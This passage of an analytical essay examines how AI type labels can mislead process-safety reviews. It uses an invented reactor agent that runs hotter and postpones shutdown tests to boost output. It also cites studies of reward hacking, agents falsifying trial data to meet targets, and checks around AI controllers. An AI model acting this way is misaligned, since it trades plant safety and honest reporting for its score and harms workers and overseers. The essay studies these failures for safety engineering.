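| Runs hotter | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0074 |
| Does both | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

The simple formula overstates the final figure of 0.02 accidents a year because it counts every demand that arrives while the shutdown is broken, whereas a real company would repair the shutdown after the first accident. The shutdown breaks about once in fifty years, so 0.02 accidents a year would mean that every hidden fault led to an accident, but tests would find some faults first. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be well below 1, and here it is 2.

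For a single shutdown that the company repairs after an accident, a better approximation is

*h* = *λ* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*dT*)) / (*dT*)],

where *h* is the accident rate and *d* the demand rate. This puts the final rate at 0.011, about twelve times the starting rate. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, found the same tendency when they simulated protection with two channels. The standard formula increasingly overstated the risk as demands became more frequent, partly because a demand can reveal one broken channel while the other still works.

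Nothing at the plant has broken and the agent is still the same type of AI, whether the factor is twelve or twenty. A relief valve behind the shutdown would lower every figure in the table, but the proportions would stay the same if the valve were equally reliable in every case.

The company could try to compensate by testing more often. To get back to 0.001 with one demand a year, technicians would have to test the shutdown about every five weeks. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, warn that very frequent tests cause operational problems and wear out the equipment. They suggest giving some credit when the safety function responds successfully to a real demand.

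### How plausible the shift is

*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) explains that the most economical way to run a plant usually involves holding some variables at their highest or lowest permitted values. Keeping a margin from these limits guards against unexpected disturbances, but it costs money, as *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) shows for drug manufacture.

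An optimiser doesn't account for such a margin unless somebody includes it in the calculation. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), the optimiser of a simulated vinyl acetate plant sets the reactor's inlet temperature, among other things, to maximise profit. The profit formula subtracts costs such as processing recycled gas, but it has no term for how often a shutdown is triggered. The engineers must account for that themselves, for instance through the limits they set.

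Conventional software can also exceed a limit. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) describes a simulated reactor that had to stay below 420 kelvin for safety and within its maximum volume. A standard optimising controller had a 66% chance of breaking these limits, because the process could differ from its predictions. An AI controller that used machine learning and left room for error reduced that chance to 9%, but performed somewhat less well.

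Other simulations also suggest that an agent could reduce demands. *OperAItor* (2026) tested language-model agents on plant faults, with 11 independent safety functions in place. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the fault scenarios. With three of the four models, and a check on each proposed action, it stopped in five to eight.

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a model kept a reactor's average peak pressure at 2,774 kilopascals, below the 3,000 that triggers a shutdown. To do this, it fed in about 19% less material than the full conventional control system, which kept the pressure almost as low and produced more. The invented company's scoring would instead encourage a model to give up safety for output.

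No reported accident at a process plant clearly fits the invented case. Few plants yet give AI this much control, and a rise in demands on the shutdown system could go unreported for years if the system kept working. Buncefield comes close, but no optimiser caused the gauge there to stick.

The nearest cases outside industry are only partly similar. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, mentions the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading in an emergency. Those protections came after the accident, whereas the reactor's agent puts more strain on a protection that already exists. The essay also discusses social media feeds, which people blame for many social harms, but researchers still dispute how much harm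 the feeds cause. The reactor case therefore illustrates a possible mechanism, without indicating how often it occurs.

### Four errors a review can make

The review team at the reactor left the hazard off its list because it asked only whether the agent might be wrong, and the agent was doing exactly what the company rewarded. An ordinary HAZOP might have missed the hazard too. The guide word "more" would have led the team to consider high temperature, but the team could have noted the shutdown as a safeguard and copied the old demand rate from the operators' records. To find the hazard, someone had to ask how the agent would raise its score if it worked perfectly.

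Suppose an engineer does ask this, and a colleague answers that only a self-aware AI would pursue output at the expense of safety. The team then puts the question aside until such systems exist, even though the hazard is already present. A longer checklist wouldn't help, because the team has already found the hazard and is wrong only about when it arises. The National Safety Council's advice to leave general AI out of safety discussions could encourage the same mistake if a team applied it to everything that sounds like a goal.

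Existing systems show this behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping forms of "reward hacking", in which an agent earns its reward in an effective but unintended way. In the first, the reward itself is flawed; in the second, the agent's surroundings allow a shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. Running the reactor hotter is an example of the first, since the company rewarded output without accounting for the strain on the shutdown. Postponing the tests is closer to the second.

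*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on office and industrial tasks with a performance target and rules to follow. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. It changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the changes corrections. Most of the twelve models broke ethical, legal or safety rules in at least a quarter of their runs. The tests were deliberately difficult, and other AI models judged the results without human checks, so the figures don't predict how often agents misbehave at work. The tests do show that existing agents, not only some future type of AI, can break a rule to meet a target.

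A team can also find the hazard but choose the wrong safeguard. If the labels have led it to expect sensor errors and wrong outputs, it may buy a third thermometer or ask an operator to approve every change. A third thermometer adds little when the existing ones are already correct. Each temperature and test date is within the rules, so an operator who sees them one at a time has little reason to object. The Knight Institute's essay also warns that a person who must approve every action tends to start approving them without scrutiny.

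*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes stronger protection at a real test plant that dries air for industrial use. Every command from the agent passes through fixed code, which checks the permitted range, the size of each step, the total change and whether a person has adjusted the plant recently. These checks would stop a sudden, dangerous jump in temperature and might slow a gradual rise, but none of them counts how often a shutdown occurs.

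At the reactor, the engineers could take the test dates out of the agent's control, which by the simple formula would cut the accident rate from 0.02 to 0.01. They could also lower the maximum temperature until demands fell back to one in ten years, which would reduce the rate to 0.001. They could log every demand to check whether the new limit was working.

A safeguard that looks suitable can make things worse. For the weakest performer in *OperAItor*, the small model Llama 3.2 3B, adding a second language model to judge its actions raised the number of plant stops from 13 to 15. Checks based on fixed rules reduced the number to seven. Counting safety tests could also mislead a company. In HSE's illustrative example, technicians fully test a valve only every four years, and its failure probability is 0.032. Partial tests every three months reduce this to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests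 couldn't bring it below 0.014, because they never check some of the ways the valve can fail. An agent scored on the number of tests could run hundreds of partial ones and leave the important faults undiscovered.

The last of the four errors is to treat different systems alike because they share a type. The chemical company Evonik reported in November 2026 that AI at two of its sites recommends efficient operating points, in part by trimming the margins that protect product quality. Its first applications cut steam use by about 6%. Operators make the final decision. Both this system and the reactor's agent would count as limited memory and narrow AI, but only the agent can change a temperature itself.

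Even systems with the same job can differ greatly. All the models that Li and colleagues tested belong to one type under the popular definitions, yet the share of runs in which they broke rules ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The wording of the task also mattered. The models falsified or manipulated data in about two-thirds of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in fewer than one in twenty when preparing a grant application with nearly the same data checks. A company that approved the reactor's agent because a previous limited-memory product had been safe would have very little evidence for its decision.

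### Alarm about a harmless system

The opposite error is to judge a system dangerous only because it appears to have feelings. Suppose the same plant has a chatbot that tells staff what the canteen is serving, and it writes that it is lonely and afraid of being switched off. The chatbot can't send messages to anyone else or change any records, and it has no connection to the reactor.

A safety committee that associates danger with self-awareness might spend its next meeting on the chatbot and approve the reactor's agent with little discussion, because the agent only sends temperatures and dates. The committee would have worried about the wrong system. Whether the chatbot feels anything is a serious moral question, but it is separate from the plant's safety.

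The committee would have good reason to discuss the chatbot if staff started asking it how to isolate a valve, but the chatbot's remark about loneliness would still be the least useful place to start.

### The case for type lists

Type lists can temper both fear of AI and misplaced trust in it. A manager who has read about superintelligence may want to ban a harmless scheduling tool, or may believe a salesman who says the product understands the plant. In either case, calling the product "narrow" reminds the manager that it was made for particular tasks. PSM Report makes a similar case for accurate terms, arguing that language models "are not conscious minds" and that professionals should therefore be very cautious about letting AI make decisions.

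That caution is sensible, but PSM Report gives a better reason for it. It says that language models are weaker in new situations and may miss what an experienced operator notices, such as an unusual sound. Even this warning is about incompetence, whereas the reactor's agent causes trouble because it does its job well.

The lists also direct attention to failures that happen now. The Knight Institute's essay describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in effect it relied on doctors having already suspected the condition it was meant to predict. A team that asked what data a limited-memory system had learned from might have caught this. The review was also right to look for false temperature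 readings at the reactor, since one could kill someone.

The best argument for the lists is that a rough vocabulary may be better than none. A safety officer who knows the term "limited memory", and not just that a product is "AI-powered", can at least ask which data the product used and whether it is still learning. This argument is strongest where people have no other method. It is weaker for a process safety team, which already has guide words, demand rates and records of past failures. The lists do such a team little harm as a first introduction, as long as nobody treats the AI type as the result of the hazard study.

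### Ordinary safety engineering without the lists

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can and should keep control of AI, as they have with electricity and the internet. It recommends methods that safety engineers already use, such as fail-safes, circuit breakers and backup components. It also recommends "least privilege", the computer security rule that a system should have only the access its task requires. Under that rule, the reactor's agent would not have controlled the test dates.

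This approach doesn't need either of the popular lists. The essay calls "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery terms and says that power matters instead, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. To an engineer, this would be a question about which valves the software can move. The essay does rank computing methods by how little programming a new task requires, but engineers can fit a circuit breaker without first placing a product in that ranking.

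The reactor is also a harder case for the essay's argument that companies will discover over-literal systems before trusting them with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. But the reactor's agent breaks no rules. With one demand a year, a six-month trial has about a 61% chance of passing without a demand, and the chance of an accident in any one year is at most about 2%, so the trial would probably end with higher output and a clean record.

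The essay acknowledges that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing unintended behaviour. Its example is a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. The essay predicts that such agents will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world situations. That may be true of an agent that has to run a whole company, but running a reactor with a few controls and a clear score is much more like the boat race.

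Ordinary safety engineering can still deal with the reactor if it covers how often the shutdown system is needed as well as the system itself. The company could approve the agent on the condition that the shutdown system is needed no more than once in ten years, and review that approval whenever the system activates or the reactor starts running closer to its limit.

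## Do category labels change how people judge risk?

Experiments suggest that labels and lists do change how people judge machines and risks. Most of the participants were members of the public. The reactor review team that missed a hazard after starting from the labels "limited memory" and "narrow" is imaginary, and none of the experiments described here gave safety practitioners a list of AI types. The results support only part of the hypothesis. People who read that a machine has feelings tend to assume that it also acts on its own. But whether it has feelings makes no clear difference to how harmful they consider AI when they know separately whether it acts on its own.

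### The assistant and the cool breeze

Stories about AI often give a machine both feelings and independence. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience, which is close to consciousness, as the capacity to sense and feel.

The researchers first studied what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to ordinary Americans. One group wrote definitions and another ranked abilities. People linked autonomy with free will, self-control, making one's own choices and changing one's own goals. They linked sentience mainly with feelings such as pain and pleasure, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. The self-aware type in the popular lists combines a similar mix of traits. The writers who moved desires and goals up to that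 level may have written down what many of their readers already believed.

In the four main experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed contented for a long time. Other participants read that Corion couldn't turn itself on or that it felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake one afternoon and made it work overtime.

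Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general. To measure perceived harm, the researchers asked them to rate their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. One statement was that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. Each trait raised perceived harm by about half a point. Psychologists usually report such a difference as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Here *d* was 0.28 for autonomy and 0.32 for sentience, which are small effects. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous or sentient Corion would give the higher harm rating about 58% or 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

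So far, sentience seems to alarm people about as much as autonomy does. But people who read about the sentient Corion also rated its autonomy 37 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who read about the non-sentient one, even though the descriptions covered only what it could sense and feel (*d* = 1.64, a very large effect). The reverse happened in the first experiment, where people rated the autonomous Corion's sentience about 30 points higher.

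In the third and fourth experiments, every participant therefore learned about both abilities, with Corion described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table compares the results. The formula *d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*) converts the *F* statistics published for the last two experiments into roughly the same units as the other results. Here *N* is the number of people, and *F* compares the differences between groups with the variation within them.

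| Experiment | People | Autonomy's effect on perceived harm (*d*) | Sentience's effect on perceived harm (*d*) | Sentience's effect on perceived autonomy (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: autonomy only | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Second: sentience only | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| Third: both varied | 741 | 0.24 | None detected | 0.44 |
| Fourth: both varied, with the words "autonomy" and "sentience" removed as labels | 1,451 | 0.11 | None detected | 0.42 |

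The last two experiments count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that people tie danger to awareness itself. Once participants knew whether Corion acted on its own, learning that it could feel made no detectable difference to how harmful they considered AI. Its independence did affect their judgments, though by the fourth experiment the effect was tiny.

The second experiment, however, suggests how the error could arise. The popular lists don't separate what a machine feels from what it can do by itself. When an explainer describes a future machine as self-aware, readers have to guess how autonomous it is, and Corion's readers assumed a good deal of autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues think that sentience seemed threatening in the second experiment because it made people think of autonomy, and an exploratory analysis of the fourth gave this some support. They also suggest a different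 explanation, that news coverage of AI had changed by the third experiment, after the release of ChatGPT.

Effects on opinions about what to do were less consistent. Sentience raised support for banning advanced forms of AI in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Autonomy did not change support in any experiment. A practitioner's rating of a hazard could likewise change slightly without affecting whether the site buys the product.

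Sentience did reliably make people more concerned about how AIs should be treated, although in the second experiment this was clear on only one of two measures. This suggests that the safety committee that spent its meeting on a lonely canteen chatbot may have been worried for the chatbot rather than about what it might do to them.

### From Corion to a chemical plant

For a safety engineer assessing a real product, the main difference from the Corion experiments is that the lists usually classify the product as not self-aware. It would be harmful to infer from this that the product can't act on its own. The Corion experiments can't show whether people make this inference, because every description either gave Corion an ability or explicitly denied it. Without a neutral description for comparison, we can't tell whether the 37-point gap arose because having feelings made Corion seem more independent,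 because lacking them made it seem less so, or both.

The questions about harm also concerned robots and AIs in general. A participant could finish the experiment more worried about future generations and still consider a particular valve-control program safe. The experiment also didn't require participants to list what could go wrong, which is the part of a safety practitioner's job that a label might harm most.

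Even the autonomy in the story is unusual. Corion abandons its work to pursue a new interest, whereas the reactor's agent never stops pursuing the company's production target. An engineer who has learned to worry about machines that choose their own goals might see that the agent is doing as instructed and feel reassured.

The participants came from an online survey platform, and between 12% and 24% of them worked with AI, depending on the experiment. Safety practitioners might be harder to mislead, since their job is to ask how equipment fails, but they might also know no more about AI than anyone else. The experiments are good evidence that descriptions of feelings affect beliefs about independence, but we can't tell from them how large the effect would be among engineers.

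### Chickens, rocks and self-driving cars

Corion doesn't exist, and people may think more carefully about products they know. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 American adults to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each participant saw half of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Two questions were about what the researchers call agency: how far the thing can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can control itself. Two more were about physical or emotional pain and pleasure.

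People thought AI systems had some ability to plan but very little ability to feel. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest among the AIs for agency, about the same as a chicken. A robot dog called Jennie scored highest among them for feeling, but far below an ant.

This is another difficulty for the hypothesis. If people believed that only a machine with feelings could have goals, they should have rated Cicero as low on planning as on feeling. They can evidently separate the two when asked about each one. A training course that also asked about them separately might prevent some of the confusion that the word "self-aware" causes.

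The scores for planning were still low. On average, people placed AI systems between lifeless objects and ants. That view is a poor guide to hazards now that AI models can break into a simulated company network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. A practitioner who shared it would be right not to worry about ChatGPT's feelings, but could badly underestimate what a system built on a similar model might do with access to an industrial plant. Opinions may also shift quickly with experience. Ladak and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people credited ChatGPT with more agency and feeling after seeing three short prompts and its replies. A supplier's demonstration could therefore affect a safety officer more than a page about the four types.

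Participants in the study rated how wrong it would be for each system to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome, but not how dangerous it was. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest of the AIs, about level with a chimpanzee, while Cicero scored fairly low. Ladak and colleagues warn that when people hold a machine responsible, they may excuse its developers. At a plant, accident investigators could then stop at "the AI decided to open the valve" without asking who had set its target.

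### Names on the dashboard

"Full Self-Driving" is itself a label, but the participants also saw a picture and a description, so their ratings don't show what the name contributed. A 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, came closer to testing names alone. It asked roughly 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them only the names. All five systems needed the driver's constant attention. Yet 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". For each of the other four names, such as "ProPILOT Assist", the share was 33% or less.

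Since the drivers had only a name to go on, this is clearer evidence about labels than the ratings of real products. But some were probably remembering news about Autopilot. An engineer at a plant would normally also have a manual, a contract and a supplier to question, so the name should matter less. It could matter more at the start of a purchase, when a manager decides whether a product needs a full safety study.

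The word "AI" can itself affect how people judge risk. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted automated decisions more when they had a specific field in mind, such as public health, and were warier when they thought about AI in general. A supplier might therefore face fewer questions if it called a program "advanced process control" instead of "AI".

### What people overlook when a branch is missing

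A type list can also mislead people by leaving things out. The four types don't cover goals or access, and a classic experiment with car mechanics suggests that many practitioners wouldn't notice.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) republished the 1978 experiment. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The experiment used one for a car that won't start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

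Some people saw the whole tree, and others saw a version with three branches missing. Removing branches doesn't change how often cars fail for those reasons, so people who saw the shorter tree should have moved the missing cases to "all other problems". Non-mechanics who saw the whole tree put about 8 cases there. Those who saw the shorter tree should have put about 47 there but put only 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised the figure only about half as much as they should have.

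Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. The original explanation was availability. People judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch doesn't come to mind. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared this explanation with ambiguity (people may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to) and credibility (people may assume a competent author has included everything important). They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it, but that credibility played no part.

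The result about credibility matters because writers who leave out Hintze's name often present the four types as an official classification. Telling practitioners that one researcher wrote the list for a magazine article would help if they overlook missing rows only because they trust the author, but not if the missing rows don't occur to them.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers another explanation, which could apply even when people know what a list leaves out. People seem to start by giving every item an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. They would start at about 14% per item on a list of seven and 25% on a list of four. In five studies, people's estimates depended on how the researchers had divided up the possibilities. The paper concludes that availability, ambiguity and a wish to please the experimenter can't fully account for this.

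If the same habit affected a safety committee, the length of the list would matter as well as its content. A committee that began by dividing its concern equally among the four types would give half of it to theory-of-mind and self-aware AI, neither of which exists. With the seven-type list, it would give four-sevenths to hypothetical types. It would probably then shift some concern to the systems it owns, but perhaps not enough. This is only a prediction, because the experiments asked people to judge the probabilities of events rather than to divide their concern among types of AI.

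Categories may also make things look more alike than they are, or further apart. In experiments that Myron Rothbart and colleagues published in 1997, people judged items more similar when an arbitrary boundary put them in the same group. In 2010 Arul and Himanshu Mishra found that people felt safer from a disaster in another state than from an equally distant one in their own, and that a thicker border on the map strengthened the feeling. A company that approves one limited-memory product because another was safe may be overestimating how similar the two are. Engineers may be overestimating distance if they feel that goals are a remote problem because the popular lists place them among machines that don't exist yet. Neither set of experiments involved AI, and a heading in a table may have much less influence than a state border.

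### Whether expertise protects people

Knowing the subject reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate when branches were missing, but they still didn't adjust fully. The research on equal shares also found a smaller bias among people who knew the subject, though top experts in decision analysis, the study of how to make good decisions, were still susceptible to it.

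A process safety engineer judging an AI agent knows process safety very well but may know almost nothing about AI. The mechanics had repaired hundreds of cars, while few engineers have seen even one reactor run by an AI agent. The mechanics' results may therefore overstate how well engineers would notice omissions when judging AI.

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, explains why experience may not carry over to new kinds of system. Experts are good at recognising patterns they have met many times, so they can often find errors in a design because something looks wrong. Omissions are harder to find, and an expert who judges that a fault tree is complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees from similar projects. Strigini argues that people can develop this judgment only if they have seen enough similar problems and learned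 how their earlier judgments turned out. He asks whether an expert on the safety of electromechanical equipment can still be trusted to judge equipment that runs on software.

Practitioners have had little chance to meet either condition for AI agents in plants. An engineer might notice at once that a study of a pump omits a blocked outlet, but have no memory of a similar study that omitted an agent's production target. According to Strigini, experts tend to make mistakes by applying a familiar rule in the wrong situation. The reactor's review team did much the same when it treated the agent like an instrument that might give a false reading.

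Strigini cautions that the psychological research he draws on used small samples, and that scholars disagreed about how bad people's intuitive judgments are. A HAZOP also relies on much more than intuition. Its guide words should remind people of some branches they would otherwise forget, but they help less with a hazard that none of them suggests.

### What AI experts believe

Another way to study the question is to ask people what they believe about AI and see whether their answers depend on what they have learned. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about risk.

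One of the ideas was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that can do more than the people checking them. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Experts who knew Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own (29% against 41%).

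These answers tended to go together. Field describes two outlooks: AI as a controllable tool, and AI as an agent that may be hard to control. Experts with the first outlook were less familiar with safety research and more likely to believe that people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The two outlooks differ on goals and control, which are much more relevant to the hazard from the reactor's agent than the difference between limited memory and self-awareness.

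Consciousness seems to have played a smaller part. Of the experts, 57% agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, might have a welfare that people should care about. Field found that this belief had little connection with their other views, although the safety researchers agreed with it more strongly than the rest. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. AI experts, at least, can believe that a machine might matter morally or that it is dangerous without believing both.

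The survey can't show that learning about scalable oversight changes anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read safety research, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Only about 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so 15% of them is about four people. Roughly one in ten of those invited took part, and the experts most interested in safety may have been the most likely to respond.

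Field also tried to change opinions directly. Each expert read one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on how AI could come to pursue the wrong aims and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had caused it. If a passage by a leading researcher barely changes the views of people who know AI well, a table of four types may not change an experienced engineer's views much either. But the experts had formed their views long before, and a table might have more influence on someone who first meets the subject on a safety course and has fewer opinions about it.

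Safety practitioners have a different background from these experts, so the percentages don't apply to them. The National Safety Council found that 90% of safety professionals think AI needs guardrails, but those professionals could be worried about fabricated accident reports, stolen data or self-aware robots. A more useful survey would describe a particular system and ask practitioners what they think it could do wrong.

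### How to test practitioners

An experiment could settle much of this. It would need working safety practitioners, a description of a realistic system and a way to score the hazards they find.

Suppose each participant reads two pages about a plant like the one with the AI-run reactor. The pages describe what the agent controls, how the company scores it and who chooses the test dates for the shutdown, but don't point out any hazard. Researchers then randomly assign participants to three groups. The first gets nothing more to read. The second gets a page on the four types, which classes the agent as limited memory. The third gets a page of the same length on something harmless, such as the supplier's history, in case any additional reading distracts people. The first and third groups would also provide the neutral comparison that the Corion experiments lacked.

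Everyone would have half an hour to list what could go wrong and rank the five most serious hazards. Beforehand, a separate panel of process engineers and AI specialists would study the same plant for several days and agree on its main hazards. Some would come from errors, such as a false temperature reading. Others would come from the agent's target, such as running the reactor hotter, or from its access, such as postponing tests. The people scoring the answers wouldn't know which group each answer came from.

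If the hypothesis is right, the group with the type list should miss more hazards that come from the agent's target and access than the other group, but find about as many that come from errors. If it misses more hazards of every kind, the list probably just used up time, and if it finds more, the list is useful.

The study would need about 170 practitioners in each group, or about 510 in total. This assumes that half of those without a list notice that the agent will run the reactor hotter, that only 35% of those with the list do, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect as small as autonomy's in the last Corion experiment would take about 1,300 practitioners per group, probably more than anyone could recruit, but an effect that small would hardly matter at a plant.

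Participants could also read about the canteen chatbot that writes about being lonely, and divide 100 hours of review time between it and the reactor's agent. This would test the opposite error, in which people worry about a harmless system because it seems to have feelings. Participants would then rate how independently each system acts and how much it feels, so that researchers could check whether the list had changed beliefs about independence, as the story about Corion's feelings did. These questions would come last because asking them earlier would draw participants' attention to independence and feelings.

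Many practitioners will have seen the popular lists, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the effect. The researchers could ask participants at the end whether they had seen one, and analyze those who hadn't separately. They could also work with a training provider that teaches the four types to some classes and leaves them out of others, and test everyone a month later. That would be closer to how people come across the lists, though some would have forgotten them by then.

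A bigger problem is that teams usually do hazard studies, and a team needs only one member to spot a hazard. If five people each have a 50% chance of noticing it and think independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If a type list cuts each person's chance to 35%, the team's chance is still 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. A drop of 15 percentage points for each person therefore becomes a drop of about 9 for the team. However, colleagues who have all taken the same course may overlook the same things, and then a team of five would do little better than one person. A second trial should therefore test whole teams, some whose members all learned the same list and some whose members trained in different places.

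## Which classifications help an engineer find the hazards?

Several published schemes cover matters that the popular lists of AI types leave out, such as whether the AI affects a safety function, what it can act on and whether anyone can show that it works. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety, fits the reactor most closely because one of its categories covers AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. System-theoretic process analysis, a method that starts from possible accidents and works backwards, would probably explain the hazard better. There is little evidence so far that either one helps engineers find more hazards.

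### How the AI relates to the shutdown

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers three uses of AI: carrying out a safety function, controlling machinery while ordinary safety equipment protects people from it, and helping engineers design a safety function.

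The committee sorted AI in two ways, by how a plant uses it and by whether engineers have methods to assure that it is safe enough. Neither depends on whether the AI has feelings or self-awareness. This table summarizes the six levels of use, with invented examples for the reactor.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to cut off the feed |
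| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make its decisions | A program inside the shutdown that looks for faulty thermometers and reports them |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, for a function that can make decisions automatically | AI that helps write the rules for cutting off the feed |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, for a function that can't make decisions | AI that helps design the shutdown's fault display |
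| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent that runs the reactor hotter |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The canteen chatbot |

The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand would usually be Class I. Existing standards cover only part of what Class II technology needs, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests to cover the rest. In Class III, the standards also fall short, and engineers can't identify extra requirements and tests that would fill the gap.

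A single product can have components in more than one class. The basic software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, because engineers can check them like any other code, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

The level and the class together determine which methods a company can use. At levels A1 to C, it can use existing methods for Class I, and existing methods plus the extra requirements for Class II. The committee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough for Class III at these levels, whether the AI is inside a safety function or only affects it indirectly. At level D, the class doesn't matter, and ordinary ways of reducing risk are enough. The scheme allows a system to keep learning while in use only at level D.

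The classes measure how well people can check a system, which has little to do with how capable it is. A strong chess program whose rules an engineer can inspect might be Class I, while a crude neural network that nobody can interpret might be Class III. The popular lists don't make this distinction and would put both a checkable and an uncheckable valve controller under "limited memory".

### Where the reactor's agent belongs

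The reactor's agent sets temperatures and maintenance dates. It isn't part of the automatic shutdown and nobody used it to design the shutdown, which rules out levels A and B. An engineer might then choose level D, because the agent can't alter the shutdown's software.

But level D also requires enough control over the AI's behaviour to prevent any effect on the safety function. The agent raises the demand rate and postpones the shutdown's tests, so it belongs at level C. The committee's example of level C is AI that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system".

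If the agent uses a large neural network, it is probably Class II or III. If it is Class III, the company would have no accepted way to assure the agent in its present role, but could change that role. Taking away the test dates and lowering the maximum temperature might qualify the agent for level D, where its class would no longer matter. The four types don't suggest any such change to a plant's design.

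However, the scheme is partly circular, because an engineer has to know that the agent affects the demand rate before putting it at level C. A team that hadn't thought of this would choose level D and conclude that ordinary precautions were enough. The example in the report may prompt a team to look for an indirect effect, but the scheme has no procedure for finding one.

The report also covers goals, in its part on how AI learns from its environment. It describes a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people. The system learns to earn more by following the same people around, so it may miss a critical event elsewhere. One suggested remedy is an independent system that checks whether the AI has earned its reward. The reactor's agent would pass this check because its extra output is real, though the check would work if the agent were inflating its production figures.

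In slides on a draft of the report, Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe three ways to build protection around AI:

- A simpler, non-AI backup takes over when something detects unsafe conditions. The reactor already has one, the shutdown, and the agent is wearing away the protection it gives.
- A supervising function keeps the AI within limits. The agent already stays within its temperature limits, so this helps only if the engineers choose limits that also keep demands rare.
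- Several AI models vote on each output. If the company scores all of them on production, they may well agree to run the reactor hotter.

TR 5469 does not cover some hazards. IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users. TR 5469 covers AI only in the second step, so it offers no method for inherently safe design, such as choosing to run a cooler, slower reaction. It also omits the stress of working under an algorithm and ways to control a malicious attack.

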